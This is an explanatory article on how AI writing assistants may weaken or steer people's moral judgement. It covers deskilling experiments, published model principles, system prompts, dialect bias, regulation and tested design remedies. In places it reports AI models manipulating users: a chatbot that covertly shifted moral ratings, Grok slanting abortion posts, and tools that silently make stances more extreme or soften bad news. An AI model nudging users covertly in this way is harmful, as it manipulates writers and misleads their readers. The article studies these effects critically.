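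Searching for polyps with software most resembles the noticing stage of the valve email, because the software marks a possible problem and leaves the decision to a person. But colleagues may disagree about whether an email is misleading, whereas a laboratory can check whether a growth is an adenoma.

### Learning to code, solve puzzles and write essays

Some people may never acquire a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, using a randomised trial for the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete a task with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an assistant that could write all the code, and the others worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz about the task without AI.

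Anthropic reports that engineers who used AI scored 50% on average, while those who worked without it scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need to check an AI's work. Engineers without AI had made more errors during the task, and the researchers suspect that they learned by fixing them.

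Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four engineers who had it write everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts, and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65%, close to the average for the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the more motivated ones may have asked better questions. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

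In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Default writing tools make help very easy to get. But people who struggle with puzzles may be more likely to ask for help, so the help may not have caused all of the difference.

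Longer-term evidence is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site between 2018 and 2025. Users whose practice records showed signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except among those linked to elite competitions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that experiments often find that people's unaided ability stays flat or falls after AI assistance, but that nobody has shown that AI is eroding learning at scale.

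Research on writing essays with AI has mostly measured memory and engagement. In a 2025 study, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or unaided. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote from their own essay, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups. The study did not test the writers' judgement, but people who can't remember what they wrote may find it hard to defend as their own.

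In a related trial, André Barcaui assigned 120 students to study with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group scored lower. The result concerns studying rather than writing, but it is one of the few to cover more than a single session.

Essays can improve without the writer's thinking improving. *Climate-control ChatGPT for EFL writing and AI literacy* points out that a learner can produce a polished paragraph with a weak argument, and that a clumsier draft may show progress in handling objections. Likewise, a manager whose emails grow more tactful after a year with a rewriting tool may or may not have become more considerate.

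### Has anyone measured moral judgement after AI use?

Several recent experiments measure what moral judgements people reach after talking to an AI. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), 130 adults judged two versions of the trolley problem and then read AI-written arguments against their answers. More than 30% reversed their judgement in each version. People with lower cognitive functioning were more likely to end up agreeing with the AI.

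Someone who changes their mind after hearing a good argument may be reasoning well, so a reversal is not in itself a loss of skill. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett distinguish being convinced by an AI's reasons, which can help people grow morally, from deferring to the AI, which can prevent or even reverse that growth. In their first study, people found human advisers more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both.

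The experiment by Lyu and colleagues, in which chatbots shifted people's judgements of dilemmas for two weeks, has the same limitation. It measured whether people relied more on rules or on consequences, and neither approach is less skilled.

*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) comes closer to testing this because it examines how people reason. Learners discussed moral dilemmas in groups that included AI teammates. The AI influenced the kinds of reasons people gave more than the decisions they reached, and supportive AI teammates encouraged reasoning about care. But the study measured reasoning while the AI was present. To detect deskilling, researchers would have to test how people reason without the AI afterwards.

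### Could AI train moral judgement instead?

Some philosophers think AI could make people better at moral decisions. In 2015, Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed a "moral AI" that would monitor conditions affecting its user's judgement, point out biases and prompt the user to consider what matters morally. Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu later proposed an artificial moral adviser that would apply the user's own principles more consistently, and with more information, than a person could.

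Such an adviser respects people's values but could still deprive them of practice. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers argued that users who just receive advice remain too passive. They proposed an assistant that asks questions, as Socrates did, to make users clarify their terms, check their facts and examine their reasons. For the valve email, it might ask whether the manager would be comfortable with the customer seeing it.

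Vallor's argument is a weaker objection to questions than to verdicts, because a question leaves more of the judgement to the writer. But questions can still influence that judgement. Asking what the customer will assume encourages disclosure, while asking whether the sixth test is really necessary discourages it. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, a chatbot changed people's moral ratings, at least briefly, without revealing that it was trying to.

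There is also little evidence that questions work better than advice. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) tested two versions of an assistant that helped people reflect on important personal decisions, one of which adapted its questions to the user's pattern of thinking. Both versions asked questions and avoided giving advice, so the comparison can't show whether people would have learned less from advice.

A flag might also teach the writer. Vallor suggested that AI could give soldiers feedback on whether their decisions fit norms of honour and restraint. Office workers ordinarily get little feedback of that kind. The customer who never learns about the failed test, for example, can't complain about it. A flag could give writers feedback that practice alone doesn't, provided it is right about the problem and explains it.

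Spelling checkers are the obvious comparison, though it isn't clear how much writers learn from them. Spelling is also easier to correct, because "recieve" is wrong in every email and the correction is always the same. "Leave that test out" is dishonest in the valve email but harmless if the test belongs to a different product, so a writer who learned only to avoid the phrase would not have learned to tell the two cases apart.

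The Norwegian colonoscopy trial is a better test of whether people learn from flags. Its researchers expected doctors to find more polyps with the software and to keep the improvement after losing it. The inexperienced doctors found more while the software was marking the screen, but after statistical adjustment there was no clear lasting gain. Twitter's prompts seemed to have some effect on what people wrote later, but those users may have learned only what triggered a prompt.

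The same experiment could test both deskilling and teaching. In the Australian proposal, people would get a chance to cheat after making moral decisions themselves, making them with some automation, or leaving them all to a machine. This would measure honesty just after the task, which may not reflect moral skill. Vallor distinguishes that skill from the will to use it; for example, a manager can see that an email is misleading and send it anyway.

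A more direct test would randomly assign people to write with or without moral flags for several months, then have everyone review 20 new drafts without flags. Ten drafts might hide a problem such as a missing test result, and ten might contain blunt but harmless wording. Researchers would count the problems people caught and the harmless drafts they objected to, since someone who objects to everything would catch every problem. People who had used flags should catch fewer problems than the others if flags cause deskilling, and more if flags teach. If flags teach, the improvement should extend to problems in drafts that contain none of the phrases the tool used to underline.

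## Who decides what gets flagged, and whose language is flagged?

Most of the people who decide what a writing tool flags work for the companies that build the model and the tool. The writer's employer can adjust some of these choices, but the writer can usually only turn the feature off. Research on older software suggests that such tools will misjudge some people's English, particularly Black Americans', more often than other people's.

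### Five decisions behind one flag

Suppose a tool underlines "leave that test out" in the valve email and adds a note that the customer may be misled. The model's developer made the first decisions behind that flag when it chose the text the model learned from and hired people to rate its answers. The model learns from those ratings what counts as rude or misleading. Hardly anyone outside the company knows who the raters were or what instructions they had.

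The developer's staff also write down how the model should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and during training its model Claude criticises and revises its own answers according to the document's principles (Fortune, 2026). For the 2023 version, Anthropic took principles from sources as different as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

Next, the company that makes the writing tool writes a system prompt, which users may never see. The company could tell the model to look for dishonesty, to look only for rudeness, or to leave the content alone. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), businesses that build products on Claude can change its default behaviour and prevent users from changing it back. Claude should generally follow even an odd instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. Anthropic's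 example is an airline that tells its customer service assistant not to discuss the weather.

According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, OpenAI can insert further hidden messages that outrank the system prompt written by the business using the model. That business may not know the messages exist, so even the maker of a writing tool might be unable to explain fully why a flag appeared.

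The employer makes the fourth decision. Administrators can often switch features on or off for all staff, and some tools let them add rules. Grammarly's business version, for example, lets a company list terms employees should avoid. The valve firm could list "failed" and suggest "needs further review", and the manager would see this as a tip about good writing. After that, the writer decides whether to leave the feature on and what to do about the flag.

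| Decision | Who makes it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text and ratings | The model's developer and its raters | Few people outside the developer |
| Written principles | The developer's staff | Anyone, if the developer publishes them |
| System prompt | The maker of the writing tool | Usually only the maker |
| Workplace settings | The employer's administrators | Administrators, and sometimes staff |
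| Personal settings | The writer | The writer |

Each decision limits the later ones. The manager can dismiss the flag on the valve email but can't ask for the raters' instructions or read the system prompt. Not every flag reflects a deliberate choice, and Google's warning about "landlord" probably didn't.

### What developers have written down

The written principles are the easiest of these decisions to examine, because the largest developers now publish theirs. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, says that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This is the central worry about moral nudging, and the document asks Claude to help people reason for themselves and to avoid making everyone's views alike.

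They also list habits that would make Claude annoying, including lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance. Commenting on "old man" in the valve email would probably count as lecturing. The missing test is different because Anthropic wants Claude to consider harm to third parties. The comparison is to a contractor who builds what a client wants but won't break safety codes. Claude should also make it clear when it declines part of a task. So if the manager asked Claude to polish the email, Claude could openly refuse to hide the missing test but shouldn't quietly water down the threat.

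OpenAI gives its models a ranking of instructions instead of relying mainly on their judgement. A few rules, mostly about serious harm and breaking the law, override everything else. OpenAI's other instructions rank next, followed by those of the business using the model, then those of the user. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that if its models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

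In one example from the same post, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI says the model should write the plan, and counts it as a violation if the model first asks the user to justify the business ethically. The rule is defensible, but it is also a moral position, since some people think nobody should help sell cigarettes. OpenAI acknowledges that deciding what is helpful and safe involves value judgements, and its staff make many of them in advance, when they write the rules.

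Both companies therefore discourage unrequested moralising, but both also let businesses change many of their models' defaults. A software company that wanted a moral flag could probably use the system prompt to tell either model to provide one. It would then have more say over the flag than the company that wrote the model's principles.

Microsoft published a draft of its own code of conduct on 14 September 2026. The 37-page draft concentrates on keeping humans in control of AI and is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal reported that Microsoft had not yet used the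 draft in training.

The code may have little effect on what people write in Word. It covers Microsoft's in-house MAI models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*) and does not bind models that Microsoft hosts for other companies (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). Copilot in Word has relied mainly on OpenAI's models, so a user who wants to know how it would treat the valve email might need to read OpenAI's document instead of Microsoft's.

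Company employees wrote all three documents. Amanda Askell wrote most of Anthropic's. Dozens of people at OpenAI have contributed text to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve changes. OpenAI says public criticism has led to many revisions, and Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is open to public consultation, but outsiders have no vote on what the documents say.

The published documents are also incomplete. Anthropic may use some narrower guidelines in training without publishing them widely, though it says these should never conflict with the constitution. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes. Intending to preserve variety may not be enough either, since a Claude model was one of the three that made writers harder to tell apart in the British experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

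### One guideline on X

The best evidence of how much a system prompt can matter comes from X, where users can click "Explain this post" to get background from the AI model Grok. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this feature on 78 posts about abortion, half supporting abortion rights and half opposing them. They ran each post five times, using the prompt that X had made public. Grok returned three one-sentence claims each time, 1,170 in all, and another language model classified each claim by the side it supported.

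When a post favoured abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion, most of the claims supported it and 4% opposed it. Grok's claims were an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to support an anti-abortion post than one favouring abortion rights, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points.

X's prompt contained four guidelines on what makes a good answer. The researchers removed each in turn to measure its effect. One was for Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", where "based" is internet slang for saying what you think regardless of who disapproves. This guideline accounted for about 20 of the 24 points, and without it the tilt was no longer statistically detectable. Another guideline, to provide only context and backstory, made more of the claims neutral.

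The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and the audit can't show whether anyone at X intended this effect. Someone reading the guideline might have expected some political effect, but could hardly have predicted this one. Publishing a prompt is therefore useful mainly because outsiders can then test it, as happened here. Companies rarely publish the equivalent instructions for email programs and word processors.

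The size of the tilt is less certain than its cause, because the posts dated from 2016 and concerned a single topic, and a language model did the judging. Grok was also explaining posts, not editing them. But writing tools follow the same kind of instructions. A model instructed in its system prompt to write confident, positive business prose may describe a failed test as one that "needs further review", even if it was never told to hide bad news.

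### How a few employees came to write rules for billions

Social media companies faced a similar problem in deciding which posts to delete. For *The New Governors* (2018), the legal scholar Kate Klonick interviewed people who had built the moderation systems at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. Facebook's early moderators had about a page of things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people, and otherwise relied heavily on whether a post made them feel bad. As the company grew and hired moderators in other countries, gut feeling no longer gave consistent results, so a small group of employees wrote much more detailed rules.

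Klonick found that many of the people who shaped these policies were American lawyers or had absorbed American ideas about free speech. In *Custodians of the Internet* (2018), the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie described the staff of most large platforms as overwhelmingly white, male and educated. He thought platforms couldn't avoid the problem by moderating less, because choosing what to remove or promote is a central part of what they offer. A company that sells a writing tool is in a similar position, since any rewrite has to use some style.

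Rules written by a few people can also change quickly. On 7 January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The new rules allowed users to call people mentally ill because of their sexual orientation or gender identity, and dropped a ban on describing women as household objects. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said its restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender had become "out of touch with mainstream discourse". Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, later criticised the company for making the changes hastily.

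Some people welcomed Meta's rule change because they thought the old rules were too strict, while others thought the new rules were dangerous. Neither group had much say in the old or new rules, although they applied to more than three billion users. A writing tool that followed Meta's rules could have flagged a sentence on Monday but not on Wednesday, even though most people's opinion of the sentence hadn't changed.

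Moderation is more forceful than a flag because it can remove what someone has published, but that person usually finds out and can often appeal. If a writing tool rewords a sentence before anyone else reads it, the writer may not notice the change, and there is no decision to appeal.

AI developers have been more open than Facebook was at a similar stage. Facebook did not publish the detailed guidelines its moderators used until 2018, when it already had over two billion users. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024, less than two years after releasing ChatGPT.

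### Whose English counts as normal?

Human ratings can make a tool unfair even before anyone writes a rule. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues studied collections of tweets that human raters had labelled. The raters were more likely to label a tweet offensive if it contained features of African American English, which many Black Americans speak and which has its own consistent grammar.

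Classifiers trained on these labels learned the same association and were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. One of them wrongly marked almost half of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect as offensive. Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from judging words without knowing who is speaking to whom.

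Suppose a tool wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages in standard English and 4% in African American English. Over 1,000 harmless messages a year, an employee who writes in standard English would get 20 undeserved warnings, and one who writes in African American English would get 40. The second employee would have more reason to switch the tool off, losing any useful warnings too, or to stop writing naturally at work.

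A rewrite can also change meaning. In African American English, "Quality be checking the valves" means that the quality department checks them regularly. If a tool changes this to "Quality is checking the valves", the sentence describes what is happening now rather than a routine, which could matter in an email about safety tests.

Large language models interpret dialects more accurately than the classifiers of 2019 did, but they can still be biased against the people who speak them. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models statements in African American English or standard American English and asked them to judge the speaker. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical murder trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, they sentenced these speakers to death in 27.7% of cases, compared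 with 22.8% for speakers of standard American English. Training with human feedback had made the models' answers to open questions about Black people more positive, but had not removed this hidden prejudice.

In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Joel Mire and colleagues studied reward models, which replace some of the human rating of a language model's answers during training. The reward models' scores matched human preferences about four percentage points less often when the text was in African American English. They also tended to be higher for answers in the English of white Americans, even when the user had written in African American English.

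Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the size of the problem in late 2026 is uncertain. A company could check its own tool fairly cheaply by running messages with the same meaning in different dialects and comparing how many are flagged in each. It should also test the English of India, Nigeria and other countries, since people there will use a tool sold worldwide.

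### How few companies supply the models?

A few companies supply the AI in the writing tools most people already have. The table gives the companies' own figures for the size of each product's audience.

| Product | Who supplies the model | Reported audience |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Google | 3 billion users (January 2026) |
| Word and Outlook | Mainly OpenAI, with Anthropic for some features | More than 450 million paid business seats (January 2026) |
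| Apple's Writing Tools | Apple, which is basing its next models on Google's Gemini | 2.5 billion active devices (January 2026) |
| Grammarly | Its own models and other companies' | 40 million daily users (2025) |

These totals overlap, because many people write in Word at work and Gmail at home. They also include everyone who could use an AI feature, whether or not they do. By January 2026, Microsoft had sold 15 million seats for its paid business Copilot service, about 3% of its business seats, though that number has probably grown. Many older Apple devices can't run Writing Tools.

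Counting products would also overstate the variety among them. Apple and Google compete in phones, but they announced in January 2026 that Apple's next generation of models would build on Gemini. If Google changed how Gemini handles a moral question, the change could reach iPhone users who have never opened Gmail. Apple does its own training on top of Gemini, so it could keep or remove the change.

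Writing tools built on models from the same few suppliers can still reflect different values, because each company that uses a model can write its own system prompt. Having few suppliers matters most for whatever a system prompt fails to change, such as the editing biases that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured.

### What can governments require?

Governments can influence a model's values by law or by what they buy. China does this most directly. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must uphold "core socialist values", and some must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A writing tool sold to the Chinese public therefore can't treat political criticism as just a matter of style.

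The US government has used its buying power to influence language models. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order criticised "diversity, equity, and inclusion" by name, so it promoted one side of a political argument while asking for neutrality. It doesn't apply to private customers, but a developer may find it easier to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain two.

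The order allows ideological judgements that the user has asked for or can readily see, which is a sensible exception whatever one thinks of the politics. An inclusive-language flag that comes with an explanation might therefore be acceptable, while a rewrite with the same leaning made without telling the user might not.

The European Union has the most detailed laws, but they fit this problem badly. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined the AI Act, which regulates AI systems, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online services. They conclude that a model that biases people's writing, "while problematic, is still legal" in the EU.

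The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them. It is unclear whether this includes testing if a model's edits shift the opinions in a text. Developers of the largest models must also reduce "systemic risks", but the Act's examples include disinformation and discriminatory content, and an edit that makes an opinion on gun control slightly firmer probably doesn't qualify. Stricter rules cover AI intended to influence how people vote, but email assistants aren't sold for that purpose.

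A duty to label AI-generated text applies only when someone publishes the text to inform the public about matters of public interest. It does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. The valve email would be exempt on each of these grounds.

The Digital Services Act looks more promising, but its duties for platforms cover services that spread content to the public, such as X and LinkedIn, and not private email. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks to free expression and public debate, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Tsirtsis and colleagues think that biased editing could harm free expression, but they doubt that judges would accept this without better evidence of cause and effect.

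The researchers then call existing rules "powerless" against these risks, which is stronger than their own analysis supports. For several provisions they find only that the law is unclear, and they say the AI Act could apply if studies showed such tools influence votes. They are right to worry about enforcement, however. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data, which an audit of this kind would often need.

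It is unclear whether governments should go further. A law restricting which moral leanings companies' tools may have would move the power to set values from a few firms to a few officials. Requiring companies to test their tools' leanings and publish the results would carry less of that risk, since users and journalists could judge the results for themselves.

### Users can switch, and style guides came first

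The usual reply to these worries is that nobody has to use a particular tool. OpenAI argues a version of this in its Model Spec, where it expects businesses that restrict users too much to lose to competitors. Competition does seem to work against features that annoy people. Google withdrew its inclusive-language suggestions within weeks, and Microsoft turned off text predictions after customers complained.

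It works less well against a bias that people don't notice. The manager can't compare two tools on how they treat failed safety tests, because neither company publishes that information. The manager's employer probably chose the tool, and may have cared more about price and security, or even preferred a tool that makes awkward emails sound harmless.

Users can choose AI models with different values. Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to what he considers "woke" AI, and a company with technical staff can download an open model and write its own instructions. But someone who chooses a model for its general outlook also gets its other leanings. A person who wanted Grok for its bluntness may not have wanted its leaning on abortion. And since rival models tend to share editing biases, switching between them would often change less than users would expect from the marketing.

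A few people have long set the norms of written English. The Associated Press publishes a stylebook that many American newsrooms follow. In April 2013 it told journalists to stop using "illegal immigrant" for a person, because "illegal" should describe an action. A handful of editors made this morally loaded decision, and it affected what millions of people read. Grammar checkers extended similar power to ordinary people's writing. In *Fixing English* (2014), the linguist Anne Curzan argued that Microsoft Word's checker had become a major force in telling people what correct English is.

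These precedents show that moral nudging by a central authority isn't new, and that a language can survive it. Newspapers kept arguing about immigration after the AP's 2013 rule. The AP announced that rule and gave a reason, critics attacked it in public, and any newspaper could ignore it. But when a rewriting tool changes "failed" to "needs further review", there may be no written rule for the writer to dispute.

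## Which designs keep the help and limit the influence?

Of the remedies researchers have tested, changing how the software picks its output has worked better than warning people about its influence, although writers preferred the more distorted text. Asking writers questions instead of rewriting for them also looks promising, but the best evidence for it comes from brainstorming, not moral choices. Proposals such as letting users choose their own moral rules are supported mostly by argument.

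### Warnings and instructions

Röttger and colleagues followed up their experiment on how AI changes readers' impressions of writers with two studies of remedies. In the original experiment, they had asked writers to rate their tolerance for different AI changes from 0 to 100. The average was 81 for making their writing clearer, but only 35 for making their political stance seem more extreme. Most writers still preferred AI paragraphs, which tended to be clearer and to make their stance seem more extreme.

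The writers may not have known about the unwelcome changes. To test this, the researchers gave 669 new writers the same task and showed most of them a pop-up disclaimer, once before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between it and their own. One version warned that AI tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their views. A second mentioned only that AI makes writing clearer and more relevant, and a third listed all four effects.

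Writers who saw no disclaimer edited 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI's version in 58% of cases. None of the disclaimers reliably changed either figure. Each group had only 154 to 185 writers, so the study could have missed a small effect, but warnings also failed in the autocomplete experiment. Writers seem to accept some distortion in order to get clearer prose.

The other study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, tested ways to stop AI from making writers seem more extreme. One was a 113-word addition to the model's instructions, which explained the problem, said that most writers dislike it, and asked the model to preserve the writer's stance. Without the addition, AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. With it, the shift was 6.2 points, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Even if the addition did help, it removed only about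 a sixth of the shift.

### Choosing among ten drafts

The remedy that worked was reranking, in which the AI writes several drafts and software picks the one closest to the writer's own stance. It relies on reward models trained on readers' ratings. The process had four steps:

1. The researchers trained a paragraph scorer on readers' ratings from the original experiment. It predicts where readers will place a paragraph between strong opposition (0) and strong support (100).
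2. They trained a bullet-point scorer on writers' notes, paired with readers' ratings of the paragraphs those writers had produced unaided. It predicts how readers would see a paragraph that the writer has not had to write.
3. When a new writer entered bullet points, the bullet-point scorer set a target and the AI wrote ten candidate paragraphs.
4. The software measured how far the target and each candidate were from the neutral score of 50, then chose the candidate with the smallest penalty. It multiplied the gap by 0.688 if the candidate was too extreme and by 0.448 if it was too moderate, because more writers had objected to seeming too extreme.

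Suppose the target is 70, which is 20 points from neutral. A candidate that scores 74 is four points too extreme, so its penalty is 2.75. A candidate that scores 65 is five points too moderate, but its penalty is only 2.24, so the software picks it.

The formula doesn't account for which side a paragraph is on. A candidate that scores 30 is also 20 points from neutral, so it would get no penalty for arguing the opposite case equally strongly. Such a reversal is unlikely when the AI works from the writer's own reasons, but models in the audit by Tsirtsis and colleagues sometimes reversed a post's stance, so a commercial version should rule it out.

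Reranking drafts to favour less extreme ones cut the shift towards extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. Writers also preferred the AI's paragraph less often, in 49% of cases instead of 59%. Readers tend to see extreme writers as confident and clear, so reranking also removed about 27% of the gains in perceived confidence and clarity.

Writers may also prefer the distorted version because it leads readers to trust them more. Röttger and colleagues gave 802 readers 20 pence per paragraph, and readers could entrust any part of it to the paragraph's writer in the hope of getting more back. They entrusted 1.6 pence more on average to AI-assisted writers, and 2.5 pence more when AI had greatly changed how the writer came across. A company may therefore have little commercial reason to adopt reranking, since users might like the tool less and earn less trust when they use it.

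A version for moral language would need new ratings, for example of how threatening an email sounds. It would pick a rewrite of the valve email as threatening as the original, so the colleague in quality would at least recognise the threat. This would help readers see what writers think, and so protect the variety of norms they encounter. It would not improve the manager's judgement, and the company would still decide which qualities to preserve.

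### Telling people that an AI has values

A bar chart may have limited the AI's influence where disclaimers did not, though the evidence is weak. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 76 Americans and 73 Indians to write two short texts with inline suggestions from GPT-4o. The topics came from Agarwal and colleagues' study and included the email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

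Some participants first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, such as the importance of family, work and religion. The researchers made the chart from GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Some of these participants answered the same questions before seeing the chart, and one group saw their own answers next to the AI's.

| Group | Share of final text from AI | Similarity between people's texts (1 = identical) |
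|---|---:|---:|
| No chart | 36% | 0.53 |
| Chart only | 24% | 0.46 |
| Own answers, then chart | 30% | 0.58 |
| Own answers, then chart comparing them with the AI's | 32% | 0.60 |

Reliance on the AI was about a fifth lower across the three chart groups than in the no-chart group. Only the chart-only group differed reliably from the no-chart group, and a test across all four groups found no clear difference (p = 0.127). The analysis treated each person's two texts as independent, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are.

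Another problem is that the no-chart group answered the 15 questions before writing, while the chart-only group answered them afterwards. The chart-only group may have typed more of its own words partly because it was less tired when it wrote.

Nobody rated the quality of the texts, so the study can't show whether relying less on AI made them better. The chart-only group wrote more distinctive texts, and 60% of its texts contained personal details, compared with 39% in the no-chart group. But texts from the other two chart groups were more alike than those from the no-chart group. The leave emails stayed vague in every group, which may be sensible when writing to one's boss.

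The chart also gave little information about the suggestions people received, most of which were unrelated to the values on it. If it worked, it probably did so by reminding people that an AI can have a slant. In that case, an inaccurate chart might work as well as an accurate one, which makes the chart a poor way to hold a company to account.

### Seven designs with thinner evidence

The table sets out what each of seven other designs could achieve if it worked as intended.

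| Design | Feared effect it could reduce | What it leaves alone | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only on request | Loss of practice in noticing problems | The company's control of the rules | Missed problems, if the user never asks |
| Active choice at set-up | Companies' power to impose moral flags by default | What the flags object to | A decision made before seeing any flags |
| Question instead of a replacement | Loss of practice in judging and wording | The company's choice of question | Time and effort |
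| Suggestions from several moral viewpoints | Loss of distinct norms | Loss of practice in finding one's own words | More to read |
| Rule sets chosen by the user or community | Loss of distinct norms, and companies' power | Loss of practice, and the user's own moral errors | Finding and comparing rule sets |
| Public input into the rules | Value-setting power in few hands | Uniformity, if everyone gets the same rules | Little, unless the user takes part |
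| Published logs of flags | Value-setting power that nobody can check | Loss of practice and of distinct norms | Some loss of privacy |

Of the seven designs, asking questions has the strongest evidence. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) asked 486 British adults to invent new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. GPT-4.1 rewrote the first idea for some participants, while for others it offered alternative ideas and then asked questions about the one they picked.

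Car industry staff rated the rewritten ideas higher than ideas from people who had no AI (d = 0.55), and the questions also raised ratings (d = 0.36). Compared with rewriting, questions kept the ideas more varied (d = 0.76) and left people feeling that the idea was more their own (d = 0.57), but they made the task much more demanding (d = 0.86). A second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students, supported the main findings.

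Variety is nearly always welcome in brainstorming, but an unusual view about hiding failed tests may be wrong. The manager's problem is closer to catching a bad draft. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some first had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both.

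People who examined assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, and people who answered the "what if" questions accepted them most often. Neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. In one of the adjusted analyses, the assumptions group judged drafts less accurately than the group without questions. Participants nevertheless rated the "what if" questions as more helpful. Users' opinions of such questions could mislead, so designers of the Socratic assistants that some philosophers favour would need to test whether their questions work.

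### Who starts, and who chooses?

Showing AI suggestions only when the writer asks doesn't by itself keep a text the writer's own. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote an email unaided, and a proposal and a cover letter with one-sentence suggestions that appeared only when they clicked a button. The order of the tasks varied. People felt less ownership of the assisted texts, by 1.0 and 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, and roughly 30% of the wording came from the AI. Some of the drop in ownership may reflect the different tasks.

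The experiment had no group that received unrequested suggestions, so it can't show which approach is better. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) tested unrequested suggestions and found no fall in ownership, though its authors had expected one. They suggest people find it easier to discard a suggestion they made no effort to get. On-request flags are also easy to avoid, because a manager who wants to hide a test has no reason to ask for an ethics check.

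Requiring users to make a choice at set-up would stop companies from treating an unchanged default as consent. Uptake can still be high, as Johnson and Goldstein's organ donation experiment showed. But people choose badly between things they haven't tried, and some Google users chose Bing only after being paid to try it. A company could ask users at set-up whether they want moral flags, then ask again after a month of use.

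Offering several viewpoints could make writers notice they have a choice. Bhat and colleagues recommend showing alternatives with cues about how each would change the text, and using a sidebar for any suggestion that might shift the writer's stance. They have not tested either idea. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025), a review of writing tools, likewise says that presenting AI text as a proposal, instead of replacing the user's words, keeps the user in control.

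Several suggestions from one model may still lean the same way. In the car parts experiment, some people received three suggestions at a time, and their ideas were not significantly more varied than the rewritten ones. The tool would have to be designed to offer different viewpoints. *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study with 29 people, found that those who had to use AI considered more perspectives than those who could not use it (d = 1.13). However, only nine people had to use AI, and their counterarguments were not much more diverse.

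### Whose rules?

If users chose their own moral rule sets, a Quaker charity and a law firm could use the same word processor and see different flags. The social network Bluesky does something similar by letting people subscribe to independent services that label posts. Letting users choose would protect the variety of moral views, but it could also entrench a user's mistakes. A manager who picked rules that treat omissions as normal salesmanship would never see a flag on the missing test.

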